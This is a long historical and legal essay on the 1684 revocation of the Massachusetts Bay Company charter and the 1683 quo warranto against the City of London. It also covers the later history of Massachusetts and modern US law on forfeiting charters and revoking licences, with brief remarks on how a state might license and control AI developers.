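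Joseph Dudley, one of the magistrates who had favoured submission, lost public support because of it. A list of nominees for magistrate that Randolph brought to London in June 1683 has the figure 1,226 beside Dudley's name, the second highest on the list. The figures are probably votes, though the list doesn't label them. On 7 May 1684 Dudley wrote to London that people now saw the supporters of submission as "enemies to their liberties and peace", and that several of these supporters had lost their posts.

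Dudley blamed a few people for misleading a well-disposed public. His account is hardly impartial, because he was writing to a royal minister whose favour he wanted. The king later appointed him to head the government that replaced the company. But Dudley also begged the Crown not to damage the colony and asked it to offer a pardon, security of property and some religious freedom.

### The second writ

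By 13 May Sawyer had decided to start again with a scire facias in Chancery to repeal the charter. His letter sets out how he expected it to work:

1. Chancery would send the writ to the sheriff of London.
2. The sheriff would reply *nihil*, meaning that he had found nobody to warn.
3. A second, special writ would go to Randolph, who would give the company notice before the return date.

The third step is surprising because two nihils were enough for a judgment, so Sawyer did not need to tell the company anything. Perhaps he thought a judgment against an entire colony needed a firmer basis. British History Online records that Randolph got a pass to return to New England on 24 May, so the government may have meant to carry out the plan.

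On 18 June, twenty-five days after the date of the pass, Chancery gave judgment against the charter unless the company appeared by the start of the next term with a defence ready for trial. Randolph could not have reached Boston and reported back in that time even if he had sailed at once, so the Crown relied instead on the two nihils.

The order of 18 June gave the company until the next term, which opened on 23 October, instead of ending the case immediately. Whether this was enough time depends on how long ships took to cross the Atlantic. The dates on surviving papers allow a fair estimate, though most of the intervals below include some waiting on land.

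| What travelled, or what the court allowed | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Randolph, from the king's declaration to his arrival in Boston | 26 July to 26 October 1683 | 92 |
| Dudley's letter, from Boston to a reading in London | 7 May to 9 July 1684 | 63 |
| A letter from the governor of New Hampshire to London | 23 May to 30 July 1684 | 68 |
| Another letter from the same governor | 16 October 1684 to 17 January 1685 | 93 |
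| Time for the company to appear and plead | 18 June to 23 October 1684 | 127 |

The exchange would have taken 155 days if the order had travelled as slowly as Randolph did in 1683 and the answer as fast as Dudley's letter. Bowie estimates the round trip at four months, which would have left the company about a week to call a meeting, agree on a defence and write it down, assuming a ship was ready to leave in each direction.

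As late as 10 September, the company's leaders wrote that rumours of the case had "amazed" them. Five days later they wrote that they were "a litle surprised to understand the procedure against us". The court's deadline was then thirty-eight days away, but a letter took about nine weeks to arrive.

The company's best chance was Humphreys, who was already in London. But the company had hired him to fight the quo warranto, and it isn't clear whether his power of attorney covered a new case in a different court. Even if it did, he would have had to answer detailed charges about events in Boston without instructions or witnesses from there. On 23 October nobody entered a defence, and Chancery confirmed the judgment.

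### June or October?

Accounts of the case give at least three dates for the end of the charter. A June date has some basis because the order of 18 June was a judgment, but it was conditional: the charter would have survived if the company had appeared and won. British History Online lists the "Rule in Chancery confirming the judgment" under 23 October, and Bowie gives the same date.

The rival date of 13 October probably comes from a misunderstanding about the Exemplification of the Judgment, the official copy that the Crown made as proof. Archontology's *Massachusetts* cites that copy for a judgment on "13/23 October 1684". Bowie dates the copy to 13 October 1685, almost a year after the judgment, so someone may have combined the day of the copy with the year of the case. England's calendar was then ten days behind the one used in much of Europe, so "13/23" means the 13th in England and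 the 23rd abroad. But the English state papers, which use the English calendar, date the judgment to the 23rd. A final judgment on the 13th would also have come ten days before the company's deadline expired.

### The Crown's case and the company's

The best argument for the Crown is that it had tried nearly everything else. It had sent letters, which the company answered late or not at all, and then commissioners, whom the company obstructed. When it asked for agents with the power to negotiate, the company sent agents without it. It had also appointed a customs officer, Edward Randolph, but he reported that local juries found against the king in every ship-seizure case, despite clear evidence. Some of the smuggling was probably real, since the *Instructions to Edward Randolph Esqr Collector Surveyr & Searcher*, from 8 October 1684, list Boston ships that had reportedly traded at Amsterdam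 and Rotterdam in breach of the Navigation Acts. The Crown therefore had some reason to turn to the English courts, because it could not get its laws enforced in the colony's.

The Crown could also argue that the company had known for almost a year that its charter was in danger. Randolph had handed the governor the first writ, along with an offer that would have preserved some form of charter. The company deliberately delayed, so its complaint that the case moved too quickly deserves less sympathy than if it had tried to answer promptly.

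The company would have replied that knowing about the first lawsuit did not give it a chance to answer the second. The quo warranto had failed because its notice came too late, and the Crown then won with a writ that needed no effective notice. The main witness earned commissions from enforcing the laws in question. The company had already dropped many of the practices that offended the king, and arguably had a pardon for the older ones. It could have stopped others, such as running the mint, without losing its whole government.

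I think of the missing trial as the most serious objection.

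## Could a corporation lose its whole charter for one abuse?

Unlike the Massachusetts Bay Company, the City of London got a hearing. Its lawyers fought a quo warranto in the Court of King's Bench between 1681 and 1683, arguing mainly that breaking the rules was no reason to destroy a corporation. Massachusetts could have made the same argument. The City lost, but Parliament annulled the judgment seven years later.

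London was a corporation structured much like the Massachusetts company, except that its head was a mayor and its members were citizens. Sawyer, the Attorney-General, accused it of acting as a corporation without the right to do so. When the City pleaded its ancient title, he replied that it had forfeited that title in two ways.

### Market tolls and a printed petition

The first charge concerned a by-law that set fees for people who brought goods to the City's markets. The Common Council, an assembly of the mayor, aldermen and representatives of the citizens, had passed it. Sawyer called the fees an illegal tax for the City's own profit. He added that Parliament had already given the City a duty on coal in 1670, partly to pay for laying out the markets. The City answered that it had always taken reasonable tolls in return for stalls and standing room.

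The second charge concerned a petition. On 10 January 1681 Charles II prorogued Parliament (suspended its sittings) while it was dealing with the Popish Plot, a supposed Catholic conspiracy to kill him. Several Catholic lords were in the Tower of London awaiting trial by Parliament. Three days later the Common Council voted to ask the king to let Parliament sit, and then had its petition printed. It complained that the prorogation had interrupted public justice. Sawyer said the petition's purpose was to make people hate the king.

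Henry Pollexfen, one of the City's two main lawyers, replied that the petition described an effect of the prorogation without blaming anyone. When the king rightly closed the courts during the plague, he argued, a man could have written that this interrupted his lawsuit without insulting the king. The other lawyer, Sir George Treby, pointed out that the king and both Houses had said the lords needed to be tried. Even if the petition was tactless, it is hard to say which term of London's charter it broke.

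The City asked for a jury to decide whether its tolls were ancient. Sawyer demurred to this and to the City's defence of the petition, so the judges decided the whole case themselves. Pollexfen argued that by demurring the Crown had admitted the City's version of the facts, including its claim that it had printed the petition to calm people.

### Juries and seats in Parliament

Bowie calls both charges pretexts. London's sheriffs chose its juries, and the juries kept clearing the king's opponents, including the Earl of Shaftesbury, who led the campaign to keep the king's Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. Many corporations also elected members of Parliament, so a king who controlled the corporations could influence who sat in the House of Commons.

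The king's supporters also tried to influence the juries more directly. According to *Atrocious Judges*, a partisan nineteenth-century book, the lord mayor pretended to adjourn an election for sheriffs because the opposition candidates were winning. The existing sheriffs continued the poll and declared those candidates elected. The royal court's candidates took office anyway, and the Crown prosecuted for riot the people who had continued the election.

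The government's behaviour after it won supports Bowie's reading. Evelyn's diary entry *18th June 1683*, written six days after the judgment, describes the lord mayor, sheriffs and aldermen kneeling before the king to submit. The Lord Keeper, the king's chief legal officer, then lectured them about the "disorderly and riotous behavior" at the sheriffs' election, which was not one of the charges. He also mentioned libels on the government, which presumably included the petition.

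But a bad motive doesn't make a legal argument wrong. An honest government might also face a corporation that collected illegal tolls, and would need to know whether it could revoke the whole charter.

### Close the market

Treby answered that if the City had no right to run a market in this way, the court should take away the market. He was willing to suppose that the City might forfeit its tolls, its market or even its Common Council, but asked how that could forfeit the corporation itself. A market's small court for traders' disputes ended with the market because it depended on the market, but the corporation had no such dependence.

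He had a good precedent in a case about measuring coal on the Thames. Sir Julius Caesar had sued a City officer in the Admiralty court over this work, and the other side complained that the mayor was extorting money for it. The common-law judges said the complaint belonged in the king's own courts, where a quo warranto could deal with any extortion. The Crown later brought one. The City claimed the right by long custom, and Coke, then Attorney-General, accepted the claim. So the Crown had already used the same procedure against the same corporation over a similar complaint, but had disputed only the right to measure coal.

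Even the Crown's supporters accepted part of this reasoning. *The Case of the Charter of London Stated*, a 1683 pamphlet that took the king's side, says that if someone has permission to hold a market one day a week and holds it on two, the penalty is to lose only the extra day. It also says that some abuses of a royal privilege deserved a fine and no forfeiture. The pamphlet still concludes that London could lose everything, but its examples make that harder to accept.

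Bowie considers the City's best argument to be that a court could close the market instead of revoking the charter, which seems right. Its weakness is that a corporation has little reason not to charge an illegal toll if the worst result is having to stop. The argument is therefore much stronger for a first offence than for a corporation that carries on after a court has told it to stop, and no court had told London to stop.

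Pollexfen also argued that if the by-law was lawful, nobody could punish the City for it, and if it was unlawful, it was void and could not forfeit anything. Similarly, a tenant who tried to give away the landlord's land but left out a necessary formality kept the tenancy, because the gift had no effect. Anyone who had paid too much could sue to get the money back, just as tenants could sue a lord of the manor who overcharged them. To Pollexfen, Sawyer's talk of usurping a power to tax was the same complaint in "stately words".

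Pollexfen's argument is clever, but it would mean that no corporation could ever forfeit its charter by exceeding its powers, since anything a corporation does beyond its powers is void. The tenant's failed gift also left the landlord no worse off, whereas the market traders had paid. Pollexfen was right that the traders had a remedy, but few of them were likely to sue the City of London over a few pence.

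### Punish the people responsible

The City also argued that the wrong people would suffer. It had more than fifty thousand freemen, while the Common Council was a much smaller body with limited duties. The council had not acted under the City's common seal, which a corporation normally used for its formal acts. Pollexfen said the council's mistakes therefore could not dissolve the whole corporation. The title page of *The City of London's Plea to the Quo Warranto*, a 1682 edition of the City's pleadings, makes the broader claim that London could not lose its liberties through the misconduct of any officer or magistrate.

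The Crown replied that any member could lose membership through serious misconduct, so all the members acting together could lose the corporation. This argument doesn't quite fit the facts, because most of the fifty thousand members had not voted for the by-law or the petition. One of the Crown's lawyers admitted that, as far as he knew, the question of how many members had to be at fault was "no where distinctly put in our books".

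A better example in the pamphlet is the Duke of Norfolk, who held the office of marshal of King's Bench and was responsible for its prisoners. If he appointed a deputy who let prisoners escape, the duke lost the office, because he was still the marshal and the deputy was working for him. If he granted the office to someone for life, an escape put only that person's interest at risk. The Common Council looks more like the deputy, because it governed in the City's name and the City kept the tolls.

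The Crown had the stronger case on this point. A corporation can act only through people, and if its governing council's decisions never counted as its own, nobody could hold it to the terms of its charter. But this shows only that the City was responsible, not what the penalty should have been. A court could have made the City repay the tolls, and the Crown could have prosecuted the councillors who voted for the petition, if the petition was really a crime. Neither step would have taken away ordinary freemen's membership rights.

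### What earlier kings had done

Before considering the size of the penalty, the judges had to decide whether a corporation could be forfeited at all. Coke had called corporations immortal. The pamphlet answered that they were immortal only in that new members replaced old ones. A corporation could end by surrendering its charter to the king, so it could presumably also lose the charter as a punishment.

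Heneage Finch, the Solicitor-General and a son of the Lord Chancellor who had decided the Chatham market case, gave the main legal reason. Every privilege that the Crown granted carried an unwritten condition that the holder would not abuse it, and being a corporation was a privilege like any other. Finch and Sawyer then produced a long list of towns that medieval kings had seized. The better-documented examples include:

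| Town | What its people had done | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | The mayor and others beat a sheriff's officer and tore up the king's writ | A court ruled that the community should lose its "liberty" |
| Norwich | Burned the cathedral | The town paid a large fine and recovered its liberties |
| Winchester | Let the king's hostage escape | The town paid 500 marks and recovered its liberties |
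| Southampton | Attacked a man carrying out the king's orders | The town paid a fine and a higher annual rent |
| Cambridge | Broke into the university's treasury and burned its charters | The king gave some of the town's powers to the university and returned the rest |

Pollexfen replied that these kings had taken particular powers and left the corporations in existence. When Edward I put his own warden in charge of London, the City's courts went on sitting, with the warden in the mayor's seat. Several of the towns later told courts that they had been corporations since time immemorial, a claim they could hardly have made if a king had dissolved them. Even the Sandwich judgment might have concerned only the town's privileges in a neighbouring place. Pollexfen also said that nobody had found such a seizure since the reign of Richard II, nearly three hundred years earlier.

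The table supports Pollexfen more than Sawyer. Most of these towns had done far worse than London, and most got their powers back after paying. The medieval penalty was usually closer to a modern suspension and fine than to a revocation. But the examples also show that kings had punished whole towns for what some of their people did, which weakens the argument that only the guilty officers should be punished.

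London also had a defence that other towns lacked. Pollexfen relied on a grant in the Parliament of 1327 that the king would not seize the City's liberties for any cause, and on a confirmation under Richard II that protected those liberties even if the City had abused them. The Crown disputed whether these were Acts of Parliament. The pamphlet argued that "any cause" meant any unreasonable cause. On that reading, the promise added very little, since a court should not have allowed an unreasonable seizure anyway.

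### Sawyer's independent commonwealths

Sawyer spoke for five hours, and Bowie thinks he clearly had Massachusetts in mind. Sawyer said that if the king could not dissolve a corporation that exceeded its charter, every corporation would be "an independent commonwealth within a kingdom". He argued that corporations were subordinate governments that used powers borrowed from the Crown. Since the king could dismiss an officer who disobeyed him, Sawyer reasoned, he must be able to dismiss a group of them. Dissolution was harsh, but Sawyer maintained that nothing less would make a corporation's leaders pay attention to the terms of its charter.

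His basic point is sound. Limits on a grant are worth little if nobody can enforce them, and a determined corporation could have accepted the penalties the City's lawyers proposed and carried on as before. A power to end the grant is also useful against a body that has defied every smaller penalty.

Sawyer showed that the Crown needed some way to hold a corporation to its charter, but not that it needed to use the heaviest penalty first. Dismissing a disobedient officer leaves the office in place for someone else, so the equivalent for London would have been to remove the mayor and the Common Council. Sawyer's own precedents also suggest that smaller penalties could work, since medieval towns had paid heavily to recover their powers. Modern licensing laws usually have fines and suspensions between a warning and revocation.

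### A new chief justice

Sir Francis Pemberton was Chief Justice of King's Bench when the written pleadings closed in the autumn of 1682. Before oral arguments began on 7 February 1683, the king moved him to another court and replaced him with Sir Edmund Saunders, who had helped draft the Crown's pleadings in the case. Bowie says the king replaced several judges with political allies, including Saunders, after the first round of arguments, but Saunders already had the post by then.

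The court decided for the king on 12 June 1683. The judgment, as *Atrocious Judges* prints it, was unanimous. Saunders was seriously ill, but the other judges reported that they had often visited him to discuss the case. The court held that a corporation could be forfeited for breaching its trust to govern the king's subjects well, and that the by-law and the petition were each a sufficient reason. It ordered the seizure of the City's "liberties and franchises". The printed text gives no reason for rejecting a smaller penalty. Another report, which Bowie quotes, shows that the court accepted Sawyer's warning about independent commonwealths.

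Saunders's role makes the judgment poor evidence of what an impartial court would have decided, but it was the law for the time being, and the Crown used it at once. The Lords of Trade recommended the writ on the day of the judgment, and Randolph carried it to Boston along with two hundred copies of the London decision.

### Surrender under threat

Most towns couldn't afford a court case like London's, in which some of the best lawyers in England each argued for about three hours. According to Bowie, Charles II had for years accused corporations of minor breaches, hoping they would surrender their charters and let him "regulate" them. His government reorganised about forty of the towns that elected members of Parliament. James II resumed the policy in 1688 and issued some thirty-five new charters after towns surrendered their old ones.

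The Crown gained power over Chester's corporation this way. Sawyer brought a quo warranto against the city in 1683, and Chester later received a new charter that let the king remove members of its corporation by a simple order of his council. In *The King against John Monk*, a much later case about a Chester alderman, the court held that the king could not use such a power to remove everyone, because nobody would be left to elect replacements.

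When a town surrendered its charter, no court checked whether it had done anything wrong. The threat worked because the penalty was so large. A town facing a fine might have fought the case in court, but one that could lose its whole government had good reason to accept whatever the king offered. This is probably the best answer to Sawyer's claim about discipline, because the threat of forfeiture made town leaders attentive to what the king wanted, which was not necessarily what their charters required.

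### What Parliament reversed

In October 1688, with William of Orange about to invade, James II tried to win back support by returning London's old charter and issuing a proclamation restoring the charters of other towns. These concessions came too late to save him, and they left the 1683 judgment in the court's records, where a later king might have relied on it.

Parliament annulled the judgment against London as "illegall and arbitrary" in the *London, Quo Warranto Judgment Reversed Act 1689*, which it passed in 1690 despite the date in the title. Under the Act, London was to remain a corporation for ever, and nobody could take away its corporate status for any forfeiture or misconduct, past or future. The Act also restored the City's trading companies and cancelled the charters that Charles and James had issued to them since the judgment.

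The Act undid the judgment after seven years, during which people had relied on the government that replaced the old one. It therefore kept the decisions of the City's courts in force, protected officials who had acted under the cancelled charters, and upheld leases at the usual rents. Anyone who had become a freeman in the meantime stayed one.

Parliament settled the matter completely for London, and perhaps too generously, because the City could now commit abuses far worse than an illegal toll without risking its existence as a corporation. But the protection covers only that status. It doesn't seem to stop a court from closing an unlawful market or ordering the City to repay money. Treby had argued for roughly this position.

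The Act settled very little for corporations other than London, and it did not help Massachusetts. Parliament didn't specify whether the judgment was illegal because no corporation could be forfeited, because tolls and a petition were not serious enough, because of London's ancient privileges, or because the king had changed the judges. It would hardly have needed to give London a special exemption if it had believed that forfeiture was impossible. In the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone still listed forfeiture for neglect or abuse among the ways a corporation could end. The Act therefore left other corporations exposed to the penalty and gave judges no guidance on how serious an abuse had to be to justify it.

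## What happened in Massachusetts after the judgment?

Very little changed in Massachusetts for nineteen months after Chancery confirmed its judgment in October 1684. The company kept holding elections every May and passing laws. The court had cancelled the charter, but the people who governed under it lived three thousand miles away, and the Crown had not yet sent anyone to replace them.

### Governing without a charter

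On 28 January 1685 Governor Simon Bradstreet told the General Court of a rumour, brought by a Mr Jenner who had recently arrived, that a court had condemned the charter. The colony's records, which the Colonial Society of Massachusetts quotes, show that the General Court kept meeting. Bowie notes that its members went on debating whether new laws might break the charter. In August Randolph complained to London that "disaffected persons" in Boston were still pretending to exercise a government.

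The Crown caused much of the delay. Charles II died early in 1685, and his brother James II did not issue a commission for a new government until 8 October, almost a year after the judgment. Randolph took another seven months to get it to Boston. If the company's officers had stopped work when they heard the rumour, the colony would have had no government.

In February 1686 the company passed a law about wills, and somebody used it to challenge a member's inheritance. The member told the court that there had been no "Governour and Company" since the charter was dissolved, and that he would not submit to laws made after that. He was probably right, because a corporation that had ceased to exist could not make laws. After a long debate the magistrates charged him with contempt and set his trial for 14 May 1686.

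Randolph arrived in Boston Harbor on a frigate on the morning of the trial, and his arrival apparently saved the man on trial. He brought an official copy of the judgment, the king's commission and his own appointment as secretary of the new government. The freemen had elected Bradstreet for another year two days earlier.

The commission put Joseph Dudley, the former magistrate who had favoured submission, at the head of a council. On 17 May the new councillors addressed the members of the General Court as "some of the principal gentlemen" of the towns rather than as a government. The members replied that without a charter the council had "no certain determinate rule" for administering justice. On 21 May they adjourned until the second Wednesday in October, but they never met under that adjournment. On 25 May the council had the judgment read publicly, as the commission required.

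Nobody fought the new government, perhaps because well-known local men ran it. But three of the seventeen councillors James had named alongside Dudley refused to serve. Two of them, Bradstreet and his son, considered the commission a scheme to reduce the people's liberty, according to Randolph.

### Records, money and land

Dudley's council soon needed the company's mint and records. In June 1686 it asked London for authority to continue the mint, because trade was suffering "for want of money". Randolph, who had included coining money among his charges against the company, now sat on the council. The Privy Council refused the request. Dudley's council also ordered the company's secretary, Edward Rawson, to hand over its records. He said he had sworn an oath to the company to keep them and could not in conscience give them up.

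The missing records mattered most for land. In December 1686 Sir Edmund Andros replaced Dudley as head of the Dominion of New England, a royal province that by 1688 stretched from Maine to New Jersey. Under English law, Bowie explains, any land that a corporation still owned when it ceased to exist went to the Crown. Land that the company had already granted to settlers should have been safe, and the king had promised in 1683 that nobody would lose private property. But without reliable records Andros's officials could not tell which land the company had granted, and Randolph suspected its leaders of giving one another large tracts. The government therefore assumed that nobody had a good title and charged landowners fees to confirm theirs. Its attorney also sued several people for intruding on what they considered their own land.

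This last accusation comes from *The Revolution in New England Justified* (1691), a pamphlet defending the people who later overthrew Andros. The two writers signed the preface only with initials, but Bowie identifies them as Edward Rawson, presumably the former secretary, and Samuel Sewall. They were hardly neutral, though they printed sworn statements to support some of their claims.

They also complained about taxes. In March 1687 Andros and his council imposed a penny in the pound on property, a poll tax of twenty pence a head, and duties on imports and alcohol, without calling an elected assembly. Andros's defenders replied that the company's own laws had allowed the same taxes. According to Rawson and Sewall, however, the company had repealed those laws in October 1683, and Andros also taxed Plymouth, which had never had them.

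That August several leading men of Ipswich agreed that their town had no duty to help collect the money. Andros's government prosecuted them. One of them, John Wise, had to pay a £50 fine and give a £1,000 bond for good behaviour. When the prisoners claimed the privileges of Englishmen, officials allegedly told them that England's laws would not follow them "to the end of the Earth". The 1629 charter had promised settlers those privileges, and without it they had no local document to rely on. The council also limited each town to one meeting a year.

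The Crown had accused the company of illegal taxation and arbitrary rule, and the government that replaced it could be accused of the same things. Revoking the charter ended the company's abuses but also removed the colony's elected assembly, which James II did not replace.

### The revolt of April 1689

Increase Mather, the minister who had opposed submission, sailed to England in the spring of 1688 to complain about Andros. James II received him kindly several times but did nothing. William of Orange then invaded, and James fled in December. William's staff drafted a letter telling colonial governors to stay in their posts. In *A Brief Account Concerning Several of the Agents of New-England* (1691), Mather says he persuaded William's secretary not to send it to New England, so Andros never got the confirmation that some other governors received.

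In early April 1689 a traveller named John Winslow brought to Boston a copy of William's declaration that he had bought in the Caribbean. He refused to give it to Andros, and the magistrates jailed him for carrying treasonable papers. On 18 April at least a thousand armed men took over the town, seized Andros and put Randolph in the common jail.

Bradstreet and fourteen other leading men wrote to Andros that they had known nothing about the rising beforehand. But that same day somebody read the crowd a long declaration, and its length suggests that at least a few people had prepared for the revolt. The declaration complained about land, taxes and religion, and said that the colony's enemies had taken the charter with hardly even a pretence of law. The Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Historical Introduction* tentatively attributes it to Mather's son Cotton.

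The rebels then had to decide whether the company existed again. The town of Lynn voted unanimously to hold an election on 8 May, the day the charter required, according to its letter in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Anonymous Opinion Against Resumption of Charter*. Others feared that reviving a corporation without the king's consent would look like treason or invite another quo warranto.

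On 24 May the surviving magistrates of 1686 compromised. They agreed to govern "according to the Rules of the Charter", but announced that they did not intend to resume charter government. In June they took oaths of office and declared that the laws in force on 12 May 1686 were valid again, except any that contradicted England's. Choosing that date presumably revived laws the company had made after it legally ceased to exist.

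William approved the arrangement as a temporary measure in a letter of August 1689, and the colony held elections every May until 1692. It therefore followed the charter's form of government for about three more years, even though the judgment against the charter still stood.

### Mather's challenge and Sawyer's defence

In February 1689 Mather told the Privy Council that the judgment was invalid because the scire facias procedure had made it impossible for the company to appear. Rawson and Sewall's later account supports this argument. They wrote that the company's former attorney brought several merchants to testify that nobody could have got a new power of attorney from Boston between 16 April and 18 June 1684. Lord Keeper North, who presided over Chancery, allegedly replied, "That no time ought to be given."

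The merchants were right about the ships. The writ's April date is harder to explain because Sawyer was still planning it in May, though the clerks may have backdated it. The pamphlet also leaves out the extension to October, but Mather had a good case even with the extension.

The councillors also heard from Sawyer, who was no longer Attorney-General. His defence, as far as Bowie reports it, seems to have rested on the company's conduct. At a later hearing he was ready to argue that the company "deserved far greater punishment" than losing its charter. This doesn't refute Mather's argument, because a company that deserves to lose is still entitled to a hearing, but it persuaded the people making the decision. William told Mather that he would not restore an independent commonwealth, though he agreed to replace Andros's government with one that protected the colonists' rights.

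Mather had more success in Parliament at first. In March 1689 the House of Commons declared that the judgments against London, other cities and the "Plantations" (the colonies) were illegal. A bill to restore their charters passed the Commons and went to the House of Lords in January 1690. Then the king dissolved Parliament, and Mather wrote that "a whole Year's Sisyphean Labour came to nothing".

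The colony's friends might have tried again in the next Parliament, but Massachusetts damaged its own case. William had ordered Boston to send its prisoners to England on the first available ship. The order arrived on 24 November 1689, but according to Dinsmore Documentation, an online collection of colonial histories, the prisoners did not leave until mid-February. When the Privy Council heard the charges against them in April 1690, the colony's agents had not put the charges in writing. The agents returned with a written list but refused to sign it, because they could be personally liable if they lost. They said the charges came "from the people". The council took this to mean "from nobody" and released Andros and Randolph.

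The prisoners' lawyers at that hearing were Sawyer and Sir George Treby, who had argued against each other in the London case. Treby was now Attorney-General. Bowie says the episode appalled the supporters Mather had recruited in London. Parliament restored London's charter soon afterwards but did nothing for Massachusetts. The hearing probably helps explain why nobody pushed hard for a second bill, but it can't explain why the first failed, since that had happened three months earlier.

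The agents also looked for a way to move the case from Chancery to King's Bench by writ of error, but found none. They then considered taking it to the House of Lords, as Sir Oliver Butler had done over his market at Chatham, but doubted that any Chancery clerk would sign the writ.

The judgment therefore stayed on record, and it ended the colony's legal right to the old terms, even though the company had ignored it for nineteen months and William had promised to respect charters. On 30 April 1691 William asked whether he could lawfully appoint a governor for Massachusetts. Holt, by now Lord Chief Justice, and others answered that, "whatever might be the Merit of the Cause", the court had vacated the charter and the king could choose any form of government he liked. Andros had ruled Connecticut too, but no court had ever given judgment against its charter, and it kept that charter into the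 nineteenth century.

### The charter of 1691

Mather still tried to influence the terms of the new charter. Treby's first draft let the freemen choose the deputy governor and gave the royal governor no veto. Members of the Privy Council objected that this would produce "a Governor of Clouts", a governor made of rags. In *[T]heir dear Idol ye Charter*, a history of the charter, Cook (2012) counts fifteen changes that Mather requested. The Crown rejected most of them. When Mather said he would rather die than consent to the revised terms, ministers told him that his consent was "not expected nor desired".

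The new charter passed the Great Seal on 7 October 1691. Its text, in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Charter of the Province of the Massachusetts Bay*, answers many of the old disputes:

| Subject | Under the company | Under the 1691 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Members elected one every year | The Crown appointed one, with a veto over laws and elections |
| Review of laws | The company did not submit its laws for approval | The Crown could reject a law within three years of receiving it |
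| Appeals | The company refused them | Either side could appeal to the Privy Council in personal lawsuits over £300 |
| Voting | Mostly church members, plus a few wealthy taxpayers | People with land worth 40 shillings a year or other property worth £40 |
| Taxes on non-members | Arguable | The assembly could tax all inhabitants |
| Religion | The company had punished Quakers and, according to Randolph, Anglicans | Liberty of conscience for all Christians except Catholics |

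The colonists gained too. They got back an elected assembly, which also chose the governor's council, subject to his veto. At the agents' request, the Crown added a clause that upheld the company's old land grants despite any defect in their form. Seven years after the judgment, this removed much of the uncertainty that Andros had exploited. The province also absorbed Plymouth and Maine. Cook thinks the colonists accepted the charter so readily mainly because they needed England's help to defend their frontier in the war with France.

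The Crown gained a set of smaller powers. Before 1684 it could complain about a Massachusetts law or attack the whole charter, with little in between. Under the new charter it could reject one law and leave the government in place. It soon did so when the first assembly tried to keep the death penalty for some religious dissenters.

The Crown might have got similar terms much earlier and with less disruption if the company had accepted Charles II's offer of 1683. Nobody can know what Charles would have demanded, and the commissions that James issued suggest that an elected assembly might not have survived. But the Crown in effect amended the colony's terms in the end, after a revocation, an unpopular interim government and a revolt.

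The new terms gave the Crown only limited control. The assembly controlled the governor's salary and could withhold it when he opposed them. The charter also reserved large pine trees for the navy's masts, but colonists cut them down anyway. In 1711 Jonathan Bridger, the official responsible for the trees, complained that juries would not convict the people he caught. Randolph had said roughly the same about Boston's smugglers thirty years before.

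## What procedure does modern law require before a licence is revoked?

Before a US agency revokes a licence, it must normally tell the holder in writing what is wrong and give the holder a chance to fix it. The Constitution usually also requires some kind of hearing, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. A court often gets involved only if the holder appeals. In 1684, by contrast, Charles II needed a court judgment to annul the Massachusetts charter, and Americans took a long time to decide who besides the courts could be trusted with that power.

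### A charter as a contract

In 1774 Parliament rewrote the Massachusetts charter of 1691 to reduce the colony's self-government. O'Kelley (2021), in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?*, counts this among the attacks on charters that pushed the colonists towards rebellion. The colonists also had the older cases of London and the Massachusetts Bay Company in mind.

After independence the threat came from state legislatures. Campbell, in *Law and Experience in the Early Republic*, found that legislatures seriously threatened or attacked seven colleges between the late colonial period and 1819. One was Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which George III had chartered in 1769 with twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1815 the trustees dismissed the college's president, John Wheelock, the founder's son. The legislature took Wheelock's side and amended the charter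 to create a new board, which reinstated him. The old trustees refused to recognise the new board, so for a time there were two Dartmouth Colleges, each with its own students and teachers. The old trustees sued William Woodward, who had sided with the new board, over the college's charter, seal and account books.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court decided for the old trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that donors had given property to the college because the Crown had granted it a charter, and he found in this exchange "every ingredient of a complete and legitimate contract". The Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so New Hampshire could not change the charter without the trustees' consent.

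This protection covered only private corporations. According to the summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, a legislature could still control public ones. The Massachusetts Bay Company would probably have counted as public, since it governed a colony.

States could also get round the decision easily, because a contract can include a term that lets one side change it. According to Cotter, Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a legislature could write such a term into a charter. Many states did so, either in individual charters or in a general law that covered all later ones. The Supreme Court later held that a state did not break the contract by using a power it had reserved to amend or repeal a charter. A state can do the same when it licenses AI developers, provided it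 writes the power to revoke into the law before it issues the first licence.

### The corporate death penalty

Courts can still forfeit a company's charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to do this for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers (8 Del. C. § 284). California and Nebraska have similar laws. Lawyers sometimes call forfeiture the "corporate death penalty". Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes it as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes, citing Backpage.com, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware revoked Backpage's franchise in 2018.

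Forfeiture is much more orderly now than it was in 1684. A dissolved Delaware company continues to exist for three years to settle lawsuits, pay its debts and distribute what is left to its shareholders, but it can't carry on its business. The court can appoint receivers to do this work. Massachusetts had no such arrangement, which is partly why Andros's officials could cast doubt on everyone's land titles.

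Delaware also keeps a form of quo warranto for companies that defy a court. Under section 323 of Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), the Attorney General must act against a company's charter if someone reports that the company has disobeyed a mandamus, a type of court order, for thirty days. This procedure answers one of the City of London's objections, because the company has already had a hearing and a chance to obey.

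However, forfeiture would be a clumsy way to stop a dangerous AI model. Receivers have to raise money for creditors and shareholders, and the model weights might be the company's most valuable asset. The receivers could sell the weights to another developer unless the court forbade it.

### Can an agency revoke a grant without a court?

In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency could cancel a patent. Oil States had patented equipment that protects wellheads during fracking and sued a rival, Greene's Energy, for infringement. Greene's Energy fought the suit in court and also asked the Patent Office to cancel part of the patent through a procedure called inter partes review.

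A panel of three agency judges decides these cases, normally within a year. The challenger must show that the patent is more likely than not invalid, and the loser can appeal to a federal court. The trial judge in the infringement case interpreted the patent in Oil States' favour, but the agency panel cancelled the disputed claims. Oil States argued that only a court with a jury could revoke a patent.

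Seven justices disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for them, treated a patent as a public franchise, a privilege granted by the government. Congress lets an agency decide whether to grant a patent, so it can also let the agency reconsider its decision. Thomas compared a patent to permission to build a toll bridge, which Congress can grant while reserving the power to revoke it. He also relied on the Privy Council's old power to void patents.

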